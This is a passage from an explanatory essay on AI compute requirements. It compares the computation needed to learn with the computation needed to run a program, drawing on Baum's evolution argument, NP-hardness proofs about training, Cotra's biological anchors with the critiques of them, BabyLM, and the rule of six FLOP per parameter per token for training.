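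So even Moravec thought that learning would need a much bigger machine than running the finished program. Carlsmith's report gives the example of ResNet-152, a neural network that classifies images, which uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. With enough memory, a 486 could classify an image in just under an hour, but training would take about 100,000 years.

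## The view that learning is the expensive part

Eric Baum, a physicist turned AI researcher, thought that producing a mind takes vastly more computation than the factory learning Moravec had in mind. In *What Is Thought?* (2004) he argued that evolution did most of this computation, and that people learn quickly because of what they inherited from it.

Baum therefore counts evolution as part of learning. Evolution's trial and error is design search, and a child's learning corresponds to training. His claim that learning takes a lot of computation is mostly about the design search.

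### A compact program

Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's one-sentence summary of his book: meaning comes from capturing and exploiting the compact structure of the world, and thought is all about meaning. "Compact" here means a short description covers many cases. A table of where a ball lands for every speed and angle of throw could fill a book, while a one-line formula gives the same answers and also works for throws nobody has tried.

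Baum trusts short programs because of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Suppose a program correctly answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the answers had no pattern, any particular program would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching them all. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of up to 100 bits, so the chance that at least one of them would match by luck is below 2¹⁰¹ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁹⁹. A 100-bit program that gets every answer right has therefore almost certainly found a real pattern, and will probably do well on new questions. A program of several thousand bits might have just stored the answers.

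Baum thought the human genome was a program of this kind. It has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 MB, but he estimated that its useful content was only about 80 million bits, or 10 MB, which would fit in the memory of a well-equipped 486. The genome contains instructions for growing a brain and inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some things much more easily than others, but it does not include anything a person learns.

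Baum's best example was language. He thought that children start with most of the concepts they need and have to learn only the labels and the grammar. An adult can take up cycling or go to medical school at 40, but cannot pick up a new language effortlessly and with perfect pronunciation. Children whose parents speak a pidgin, a makeshift mixture of languages, turn it into a full language among themselves, but groups of adults do not. Baum concluded that children have a special ability for language, rather than a general ability to learn that fades with age. Hsu found the idea obvious once he had children, who seemed built to recognise faces and to use concepts such as whole numbers.

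Language models have since learned to write fluently without a genome, but from far more text than any child hears. They show that a learner can do without the inherited concepts, but they don't contradict Baum's point that learning without them is inefficient.

### How long it takes to find a program

Suppose a researcher wants a program n bits long and has no idea what it looks like. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so there are 2ⁿ candidates. For 10 bits that is 1,024 programs, for 20 bits about a million, and for 100 bits about 10³⁰. A hundred bits can store only a dozen letters of text, but a computer testing a billion candidates a second would need 40 trillion years to try every program of that length. Running the right one might take a fraction of a second.

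Baum very roughly estimated that evolution went through 10³⁵ creatures on the way to human beings. If each creature had been a blind guess, evolution could have tried every program of up to about 116 bits. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2008) uses 10⁴⁴ creatures instead, which is a billion times as many but adds only 30 bits to the program's length. The number of possible 80-million-bit programs has about 24 million digits, so evolution cannot have found our DNA by guessing blindly.

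He therefore imagined a cleverer method that finds the best n-bit program after only n⁴ trials. For the genome this gives

(8 × 10⁷)⁴ ≈ 4 × 10³¹ trials,

which evolution could have managed. The fourth power is only an illustration. With a fifth power, the search would take about 3 × 10³⁹ trials, too many for Baum's first estimate of the number of creatures but not for his second. Palermo also points out that evolution was not looking for the shortest program to reproduce a fixed set of data, and that it is unclear what "best" means for an organism. Ants outnumber people by about a million to one.

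Evolution could do better than blind search because it improves on what already works. Programmers call this hill climbing, which means making a small change, testing the result and keeping the change if it helps. If each bit of a 100-bit program could be judged separately, about a hundred tests would be enough to find the best program. In real programs the parts depend on one another, so the search takes more tests, but it can still take far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ that blind search might need.

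Baum thought evolution had also improved its own method of searching. The gene *ey* acts as an instruction to build an eye, so a mutation that moves this instruction has a meaningful effect. Similarly, a single changed letter in a fly's genome may give it an extra pair of wings. In limbs, muscle cells attach themselves to whatever bones are there, and nerves and blood vessels then grow towards them. A mutation that lengthens a bone therefore does not need three more mutations to adjust the muscles, nerves and blood vessels.

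### Baum's own attempts

Baum tried to evolve programs himself. *Yes we think, but not like a machine does* (Hoare, 2004) describes two of these experiments, in which programs had to stack coloured blocks to match a given sequence of colours by moving one block at a time between three columns. Any programmer could see how to do this once somebody explained the task, but the evolving programs had to discover the task as well as the solution.

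In the first experiment, Baum generated random programs, tested each on 20 simple examples, removed the worst, and combined parts of the best to make new ones. After millions of generations, he had nothing like an intelligent program, and the process had eliminated any early signs of intelligence.

The second experiment replaced breeding with a market. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) again started from random computer code. By Hoare's account, about a thousand small programs bid simulated money for the right to make the next move, and whichever program finished the stack received a large payment. Bankrupt programs disappeared, and successful ones multiplied. A program could profit by making a useful early move and selling the next turn for more than it had paid, so the market rewarded steps that led towards a solution. After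 a few hundred thousand examples, the programs together could solve problems with hundreds of blocks.

But Baum had given them a function that counted how many blocks were already in the right place. Without a function like this, the results on Rubik's cube were unimpressive. One hint about progress apparently saved an enormous amount of search. The experiments are therefore good evidence both that finding a program can be much harder than running it and that the difficulty depends on how much the searcher already knows.

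By 2008, Baum thought that simulating all of evolution was hopeless. He expected computers to match the brain's processing power soon, if they had not already, but never to test as many creatures as evolution did, each in contact with the real world. He was also pessimistic about writing the program by hand, since the mind seems to contain many ingenious parts and working out each one would be at least a doctoral project. He planned to combine the two approaches. People would name the concepts a program needed and give examples, and the computer would search for code to handle each concept.

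Hsu complained that most estimates cover the computation needed to simulate a brain, not to evolve one. This complaint applies to forecasts such as Moravec's. Even a very crude estimate of the computation needed for evolution made Hsu pessimistic about AI, no matter how far he extrapolated the growth of computing power. He thought the best hope was to "cheat" by copying what nature had already found.

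Copying takes little computation because later users can reuse a finished result without repeating the work that produced it. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) separates the work of acquiring an ability from the work of using it. Its example is endgame tables in chess, which list the results of positions with few pieces left. Building a table takes a great deal of computation, but a program can look up a position in it very quickly. Training a language model is similar, in that the work is done up front and then reused. Sunehag's framework explains why acquiring an ability and using it can require such different amounts of computation, and why Moravec's estimate of the computation needed for use is little guide to the amount needed for learning. It does not imply that acquiring an ability always takes more computation than using it.

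### Hard in the technical sense

Baum thought that finding compact programs was not only slow but NP-hard, a term from the mathematical theory of how much work problems require.

The theory compares how fast the number of steps a method takes grows with the size of the problem, n. Doubling n from 100 to 200 multiplies the work by 16 if a method takes n⁴ steps, but by about 10³⁰ if it takes 2ⁿ steps. A method counts as fast if its number of steps grows as a fixed power of n.

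NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution, even if finding one seems to take much longer. A jigsaw puzzle is similar, since it is slow to assemble but easy to check once completed. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also provide a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Most researchers think none exists, but nobody has proved this.

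Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, showed that training can be NP-complete even for a tiny network. Their network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, feeding two units, whose outputs feed a third that produces the final output. Each unit's output depends on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The problem is to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds gives the correct final output for every example in a training set.

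Their proof turns an NP-complete problem called set splitting into a training set. The problem is to divide some items into two groups so that none of several given subsets ends up entirely in one group. With the items 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, one solution is to put item 2 in one group and items 1 and 3 in the other.

To turn this into a training problem, Blum and Rivest give the network one input per item. An example with only one item switched on should get the answer no. An example with exactly the items of one subset switched on should get yes, and so should the example with everything off. In the small case above, that makes three noes and three yeses:

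| Items switched on | Right answer |
|---|---|
| none | yes |
| 1 | no |
| 2 | no |
| 3 | no |
| 1 and 2 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | yes |

The network accepts an input only if its first two units both accept it, so at least one of them must reject each single item. The items that the first unit rejects form one group, and the rest form the other. If a unit rejected items 1 and 2 separately, its weights would make it reject the two together, and the network would wrongly reject the subset {1, 2}. Weights that fit all the examples therefore give a valid way to split the items. A few extra inputs and examples prevent the third unit from combining the first two units' outputs in any other way. A fast method of training this network would give a fast method of splitting sets and of solving every other problem in NP.

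Accepting some mistakes does not remove the difficulty. Blum and Rivest cite Stephen Judd's earlier proof that, for some larger networks, the problem remains NP-complete even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right.

### Loosemore's objection

In 2006 Richard Loosemore, who was also working on general AI, challenged Baum about this on a mailing list. Before anyone can prove that a problem is NP-hard, they have to define it mathematically. Loosemore argued that the definitions of learning in such proofs already assume what was in dispute, for instance that children learn grammar as a particular kind of formal system. He wrote that theorists had chosen a narrow meaning of "generalization" because they could prove things about it, while generalization in people is probably a cluster of several more complicated processes.

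Baum replied that he had never claimed to prove that building a human mind was NP-hard. Theorists had found the learning problem to be NP-hard in every case rich enough to be interesting, so he expected the same of thought and called this "the way to bet". As Baum presents it, the claim is an extrapolation from simpler problems. Loosemore's objection makes it less certain but gives no reason to think that real learning is easy.

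Loosemore also objected that NP-hardness describes how work grows with a problem's size and doesn't determine how much work a problem of one particular size takes. He invented a formula for how long evolution would take to produce a mechanism for understanding language, measured in years of a whole planet's effort. A mechanism with seven basic concepts would take 64 years, and one with 300 would take about 7 billion. If the human mechanism needs only seven, the growth hardly matters.

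His formula was a poor example of NP-hardness because it grows only as a sixth power, far more slowly than 2ⁿ. Another member of the list, Ben Goertzel, thought he was misusing the term. But the point holds even at 2ⁿ years, because seven concepts would still take only 128 years. To reach any conclusion about general AI, Baum needed an estimate of the problem's size as well as a theorem about how it grows.

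### Worst cases and typical cases

A problem can also be NP-hard even though most examples of it are easy, because the proof requires only that every fast method fails on some examples. Baum accepted this in his reply to Loosemore, but he answered that people rely on hard problems every day when they use cryptography, which assumes that nobody can quickly factor the product of two large random primes. This assumption is stronger than the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

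But cryptographers look for problems that are hard in typical cases, because a code that is easy to break most of the time is useless. Nobody chose the world to be hard to learn. Baum himself thought the world has a compact structure, which gives a learner something to find.

Mathematics is a similar case. Finding proofs is computationally hard in general, but *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that this result concerns a problem with infinitely many instances. Programs have still solved particular instances, such as the algebra problem that EQP settled in 1996.

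Yudkowsky made a different objection in a message to Baum in July 2006. If every useful level of intelligence were as hard to find as the solution to an NP-hard problem, even 10⁴⁴ trials would have been far too few. No animal before humans would have had any intelligence, and evolution would then have found human intelligence by luck. Instead, small improvements added up. He agreed that perfect intelligence is NP-hard, and probably impossible to compute at all, but thought that evolution had found better and better approximations without running into this difficulty.

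Baum's theory allows for this. His imaginary n⁴ method is technically fast, since it runs in polynomial time, and he believed that evolution's improvements to its own search made the method practical. He also told Loosemore that evolution needed only a sufficiently good program, not the shortest one, and that there are probably many equally good ones, but that finding even one of these is typically NP-hard. This last claim is hard to reconcile with a history in which each improvement made the next one possible.

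Yudkowsky conceded that evolution may have worked only on the easy part of the problem. It could have started with minds so inefficient that large improvements were easy to find, with the hard search beginning somewhere above the human level. In that case, NP-hardness might limit superhuman machines but would have little bearing on human-level ones.

### Why neural networks train anyway

The 1989 digit recogniser learned from nearly 10,000 examples in three days, although its network was much larger than the one in Blum and Rivest's theorem. Le Cun and colleagues needed only weights that let the network read most digits correctly, not the best possible weights. Gradient descent, the method they used to adjust the weights, can fail on a training set built from a difficult set-splitting problem, but handwriting has regularities that the method can follow.

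Extra capacity can help too. The theorem assumes that the researcher must use one particular small network, and Blum and Rivest noted that a different network might make the same examples easy to learn. In one case they gave, the third unit outputs yes when exactly one of the other two does, and training is still NP-complete. But a single unit can learn the same examples quickly, through a routine calculation, if it receives every product of two inputs as well as the inputs themselves. For 256 original inputs, this unit needs about 33,000 inputs in total.

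Something similar probably happens in practice. In a network with more parameters than it needs, many settings give good answers, so gradient descent does not have to find one rare combination. Le Cun's team also began with a larger network and pruned it. Companies now train language models with billions of parameters by the same basic method, without searching through every possible setting.

This fits poorly with Baum's 2008 warning that a system which can add knowledge too easily will memorise its examples instead of generalising from them. Large networks do memorise some of their training text, but they also answer questions that were not in it. Either compactness matters less than Baum thought, or a trained network is more compact than its number of parameters suggests. His theory does not determine which is true.

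### The theorem of 2024

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presented a stronger version of the NP-hardness argument. It claimed to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that no fast method can do it. It concluded that any AI systems built in the near future could be "at best decoys".

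The theorem concerns a machine that sees examples of situations and of what people do in them. From these it has to produce a program, no longer than some limit, that chooses an acceptable behaviour slightly more often than chance. If two of ten possible behaviours are acceptable, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, so the program has to do only a little better than that. The required margin can shrink as the situations become more complex, but not too fast. If learning could not achieve even this, it could not achieve human-level AI either.

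The proof links this task to a problem that theorists already consider intractable. In that problem, someone receives labelled examples and must decide whether a short program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A machine that could always learn from examples would solve the problem by producing a program from them and testing it on new examples to see whether it beats chance.

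Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out a gap in this step. The proof requires a machine that can learn from any examples, including patternless or deliberately difficult ones. A machine that imitates people only has to learn from examples of human behaviour, which are highly structured. Human chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. The proof therefore fails for human behaviour, and for arbitrary examples it shows only that some things cannot be learned efficiently, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

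To support this, he replaces "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs, and every step stays the same. The proof would then show that learning to recognise these images is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it in 2012.

A defender could answer that the theorem describes how difficulty grows, while ImageNet is one fixed task. But human-level AI is also a fixed target, because people can handle only situations of limited complexity. Loosemore made essentially the same point to Baum eighteen years earlier.

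Guerzhoy also considers a way to repair the proof. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms are impossible to infer from their inputs and outputs. If human behaviour includes carrying out any algorithm, perhaps some human behaviour cannot be learned. He replies that people have limited working memory and often write down intermediate steps, which makes their procedures easier to learn. Pointing to behaviour that depends on hidden information would also prove little. For example, no machine can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and a person without the key could not predict them either.

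Neerlandistiek (2024), a report on a talk by van Rooij, states the theorem more narrowly, saying that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Practical machine learning depends on assumptions of this kind, such as the digit recogniser's shared stroke detectors. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that suitable assumptions exist for general AI, and nobody has proved that they don't.

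Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also argue that general AI is mathematically impossible, but for a different reason. They think people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. If they are right, learning is not the main computational barrier to general AI, since no amount of training would be enough. Their argument therefore does not support Baum, who thought the world has a compact structure and that evolution had already found a program to exploit it.

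### Expensive but possible

The existence of people rules out the strongest reading of Baum's argument, because a physical process did find a program for general intelligence in a limited time and with a limited number of trials. It might still be impossible for any process on Earth to do so again with a practical amount of computation, but the theorems do not provide the quantities needed to settle this. Baum ended his 2004 book by suggesting that better methods of evolving programs, with some human help and faster computers, could well produce thinking machines.

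The claim that learning takes the most computation is much better supported. If each of Baum's 10³⁵ creatures involved only a billionth of a billionth of the computation in a human life, evolution would still have used as much computation as 10¹⁷ human lives. That is ten million times what it would take to run ten billion copies of a finished mind for a lifetime each. The assumed fraction is arbitrary, and most of the creatures probably had no brain, so the real ratio could be very different.

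The ratio also reflects the computation evolution used, which may be far more than an engineer would need. Baum's block-stacking programs got much better once they had a function that counted correct blocks, and an AI developer can likewise start with human writing and decades of research on training networks. Whether learning still requires the most computation therefore depends on how much of evolution's work a developer has to repeat.

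## How much computation human learning took

If a developer has to repeat none of evolution's work, learning takes roughly the computation one brain does between birth and adulthood. If the developer has to repeat all of it, the total includes the computation done by every nervous system in our evolutionary past. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) estimates both amounts. TAI stands for transformative AI, which in the report means AI that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. This is not quite the same as general AI, but a system that could do most intellectual work would probably count as transformative.

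### One lifetime

Cotra used Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain's speed. She assumed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

A 486 would need about ten billion years for this.

The number of years hardly affects the estimate. Steven Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), thinks 30 years is far too long, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, but using 15 years would only halve the total. The brain's speed is much less certain. Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a 30-year total of about 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

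Even if a human lifetime is the right comparison, Cotra thought a developer would most likely need about a thousand times more than 10²⁴ FLOP, though her estimate had a very wide spread. One reason was that AI systems already needed far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and someone reading three tokens a second, day and night, would need a hundred 32-year lifetimes to read them all. She also cited a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the human version typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Finally, she gave little weight to totals that companies could already afford, because nobody had built such a system, and this raised her median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

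### Six hundred million years of evolution

Cotra estimated evolution's computation by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the total rate of computation in all nervous systems at a typical moment. The animal kingdom separated from other life about 600 million years ago, and she rounded this time to 10¹⁶ seconds.

Most of the computation came from tiny animals. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes, a group of small worms, are alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra allowed 10,000 FLOP/s per worm:

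10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

Seven billion people come to slightly less, at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, and for nearly all of history there were far fewer people or none. Cotra therefore treated a nematode as the average ancestor and assumed that the number of such animals had stayed about the same. Over the whole period this gives

10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP,

or 10¹⁷ human lifetimes.

Every factor is a rough guess, and Cotra wrote that she had not investigated them very thoroughly. The worm population alone could be ten times higher or lower, and its size 400 million years ago is unknown. She also left out the cells that came before neurons. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), Nuño Sempere noticed a potentially much bigger omission. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution on a computer would have to simulate the animals' environment as well as their neurons.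 He thought this could add many orders of magnitude but could not estimate how many. A forum commenter suggested in reply that the creatures might only need to play fairly simple games for an enormously long time, in which case the environment would add little.

But evolution probably wasted most of its computation. Cotra pointed out that the size of a population depends on how many animals a habitat can support, not on how many trials an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can die by accident. Cotra gave the example of AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft using about 10²³ FLOP. She estimated that the world's nervous systems did that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If AI developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar would have been only about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like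 animals.

### Where current training runs fall

Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is 500 times Cotra's figure for a lifetime and about one 200-trillionth of her figure for evolution. Newer models have probably used more. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum discussion, suggests about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. Its calculation is for 200,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% of that speed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same total. These are outsiders' estimates, but even Grok 4 used five times as much computation as a lifetime at the top of Carlsmith's range.

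A lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with the methods companies have been using. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts the training of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 16 lifetimes, though this is an imprecise estimate inferred from benchmark scores. The model clearly could not do most of the intellectual work people do. People may have a better method of learning, have more built in at birth, or learn from richer experience than text. The totals alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

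Language models already write programs and prove theorems after a minute fraction of evolution's computation, so the distance to the evolution figure does not mean that AI has fourteen orders of magnitude left to go. However, these models learned from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. Their training built on some of evolution's results, so the small amount of computation it took is poor evidence about how much it would take to start from nothing.

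### Whether evolution's search counts

Byrnes argued for counting only the computation in one lifetime. He assumed that human intelligence comes mainly from one learning algorithm, quite unlike today's neural networks. He also assumed that people could understand this algorithm and will eventually work it out. On this view, evolution needed an enormous search to find the algorithm, but a programmer who understands it can write it down. Some details of the brain's wiring would still need tuning, which Byrnes thought a small team could do by trial and error. He gave a more than 25% chance that training would then cost less than $10 million, though he said he did not fully believe his own assumptions.

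Cotra argued that if a lifetime's computation were enough, some company would already have built such a system. Byrnes answered that a company can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also thought her thousandfold allowance for less efficient engineering counted the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's figure is already the arithmetic a computer would need to imitate neurons. At 5 billion FLOP per joule, a computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses 200 kilowatts, while the brain uses 20 watts. Another factor of 1,000 would raise the computer's power use to 200 megawatts. Byrnes expected training to need less computation than a brain uses, since a programmer would not have to imitate individual neurons.

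If Byrnes is right, the barrier is a missing idea, much as Minsky thought, and neither running nor training the system would take an especially large amount of computation. But he assumed rather than showed that a suitable algorithm exists and that people can find it. Finding it may also take many failed training runs, though he guessed that one or two full-length runs and many small ones would be enough.

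The case for counting more than a lifetime of learning depends on what babies are born with. Cotra, like Baum, thought babies may inherit some knowledge of the world and of language. A developer would have to build in that knowledge, which takes experiments, or let the model learn it, which takes extra training.

Cotra also made an estimate that counts the search for a genome but not evolution's whole history. She imagined training a model with 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the genome, that nevertheless performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain. Each trial would last about five years of simulated life, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, because some inherited abilities only prove useful over years. With one trial per parameter, this takes

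7.5 × 10⁸ × 1.6 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁶ ≈ 10³³ FLOP.

Her full calculation gave 3 × 10³³ FLOP, or three billion lifetimes, but she doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so the same reasoning implies that in 2020 a developer could have spent about $2 million to train a mouse-sized model to learn new video games quickly, but nobody had managed to.

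Her other three estimates also assume a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but here the model is an ordinary neural network with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The three estimates differ in the "horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. That takes almost no time if the network is learning to predict the next word, but may take years if it is learning a profession.

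| Basis of the estimate | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, after her adjustments | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of months to years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

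Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough. Running a model at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a lifetime of a billion seconds takes 10²⁵ FLOP, so even in the lowest row, training takes as much computation as a thousand lifetimes of use. These probabilities are Cotra's judgements, and Byrnes would put much more weight on the first row, without the adjustments.

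### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected this whole way of estimating in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the computation evolution or a brain uses depends on how it works, and that an engineered system will work differently. Mark Xu defended parts of Cotra's approach in the comments but conceded that it might fail in the same way as an attempt in 1950 to estimate how many watts AI would need. Engineers in 1950 could easily supply the 20 watts that a brain runs on, but this did not bring them any closer to AI.

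Yudkowsky also expected a new method to make the calculations irrelevant. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares this to the aeroplane, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman replied that the computing power available to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human work on AI had grown by only a few. He thought comparisons of old and new programs on old and new machines showed that more of the progress came from hardware. Vanessa Kosoy doubted this and asked whether any amount of hardware would let a 1960s chatbot like ELIZA compete with GPT-3.

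Xu answered that each method improves with more computation only up to a point, and that new methods mainly raise that point. AI can therefore improve steadily with computing power even though the methods keep changing. Kosoy thought this would at most make biology an upper limit on the computing power needed. If researchers can find methods as good as the brain's, they should match it once they have as much computing power. But by that reasoning, the lifetime estimate implied that human-level AI was very close, and she did not see how Xu's model justified Cotra's larger estimates.

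Paul Christiano described a comparison of chess programs that partly supports both sides. With modern software, a competitor could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the winner's spending on computation by well over a factor of 1,000. But the 1995 software could not play at the 2015 level with any practical amount of extra computation.

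Cotra's forecast for general AI centred on the 2050s, which Alexander now thinks is about twenty years too late. He thinks this is mostly because she underestimated how fast existing methods would improve, and he does not think the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected has appeared. This somewhat supports Cotra's approach, but even a correct date would be little evidence for the lifetime or evolution figures, because the forecast hardly depends on them. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, and that using only the neural network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast.

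### Twenty years of learning for one year of work

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that learning is a surprisingly small part of the brain's computation. A brain runs at roughly the same speed whether it is learning or working, so turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, he quotes Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the ratio of training computation to a year of work might be "several hundred million", which is about seven orders of magnitude larger.

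But Karnofsky's figure describes a future system, and the gap is much smaller for existing language models. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on one, so training GPT-3 took as much computation as running it on 900 billion tokens. A model running nonstop at three tokens a second would process about 95 million tokens in a year. Training GPT-3 therefore took about 9,500 times as much computation as running it for a year, which is 475 times the human ratio. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the ratio of training to a year of running would be about 300,000. The rest of the seven orders of magnitude comes from expecting human-level models to need far more training.

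Shulman has suggested that human learning stops early. A network as large as the brain should learn for millions of years under the rules developers use to match the amount of training to a model's size, but people die long before that. If so, the low human ratio comes from short lives rather than an efficient way of learning. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this, but he doubts that the brain's memory is large enough for this to be the explanation. People's skills also often level off, which is hard to explain if they have done only a tiny part of their ideal training. He adds that the brain probably learns too differently from a language model for the same rules to apply.

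The human ratio of 20 also leaves out evolution. A year of work at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so including Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution would raise the ratio to about 3 × 10¹⁸, far above Karnofsky's figure for AI. However, this would attribute all of evolution's computation to one engineer, when everyone alive benefits from it.

If machines can learn with a ratio of 20, training will not be much of a barrier. If Byrnes is also right that one gaming PC could run a human-level system, twenty such PCs could train it in a year, provided they could divide the work efficiently.

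### Words heard and words read

People also learn language from far fewer words than language models do. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which allow up to 10 million and 100 million words. To hear 100 million words at an ordinary speaking speed of 2.5 words a second, a child would need about three hours of continuous speech every day for ten years. GPT-3 was trained on more than 2,000 times that many words, and current models are typically trained on trillions, which is tens of thousands of times the child's 100 million.

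Word counts understate the information available to children, who also see what people are talking about and can ask questions. Still, if children depend heavily on inherited knowledge of language, as Baum thought, a model without that knowledge should struggle to learn grammar from only as many words as a child hears.

The challenge is only a rough test of this. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), 39% of the text in the first edition was the kind of language a child might encounter, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. The models may also go through the text up to ten times.

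*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the tests for the 2026 round. BLiMP uses pairs of similar sentences to test whether the model rates the grammatical one as more likely. Other tests cover basic knowledge of the world and keeping track of objects in a story. The organisers also measure whether words that are harder for the model to predict slow human readers down, and whether the model learns words in a similar order to children.

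The model that won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track in 2025 learned by filling in hidden words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the method changed how it chose which words to hide as training went on. Other strong entries combined this kind of training with predicting the next word. Better training methods let these entries learn more from the same text, so the amount of data a model needs is not fixed. But the tests cover only a small part of what a child learns, and even a perfect score would not show that 100 million words are enough for general AI.

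The rules limit the number of words but not the computation. Ten passes through 100 million words come to about 1.3 billion tokens. For a model with 100 million parameters, at six FLOP per parameter per token, training takes

1.3 × 10⁹ × 6 × 10⁸ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

about a millionth of Cotra's lifetime estimate, though a 486 would still need more than 8,000 years. A competitor could use a model a thousand times larger and do a thousand times as much computation on the same text. If that brought a model closer to what a child learns, developers could make up for a shortage of text with more training compute.

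## What training and running cost in current AI systems

### Where the 6 and the 2 come from

The calculation for the BabyLM models used six FLOP per parameter per token. This is a standard rule for training, and there is a matching rule of two for running. For a model with N parameters that learns from D tokens:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- running compute ≈ 2 × N per token

The forward calculation takes two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward calculation, which takes twice as many. Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.5 and receives the number 4, so it adds 2 to the next unit's total. The program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, works backwards, and finds that raising this unit's total by 1 would raise the error by 0.1. To find how the weight affects the error, it multiplies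 the input by this number, which gives 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. To find how the earlier unit affects the error, it multiplies the weight by the same number to get 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. It adds each result to a running total, because the weight is used for many tokens and the earlier unit feeds many others. The backward calculation therefore takes two multiplications and two additions per parameter. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for writing code, counts operations this way, for a total of 2 + 4 = 6 per parameter for each token.

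Both rules leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a formula for the computation this step takes. In a standard design, the ratio of attention to the main computation is the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the network's width, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. With a width of 10,000, attention adds less than 2% to the computation for a text of 2,000 tokens, but doubles it for a text of 120,000. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, ignored attention because it typically took less than 10% of the computation. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of 6 but also counts attention. The simple rules are good enough for comparing training with running, though they understate the computation needed to process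 long documents.

### DeepSeek-V3 on a 486

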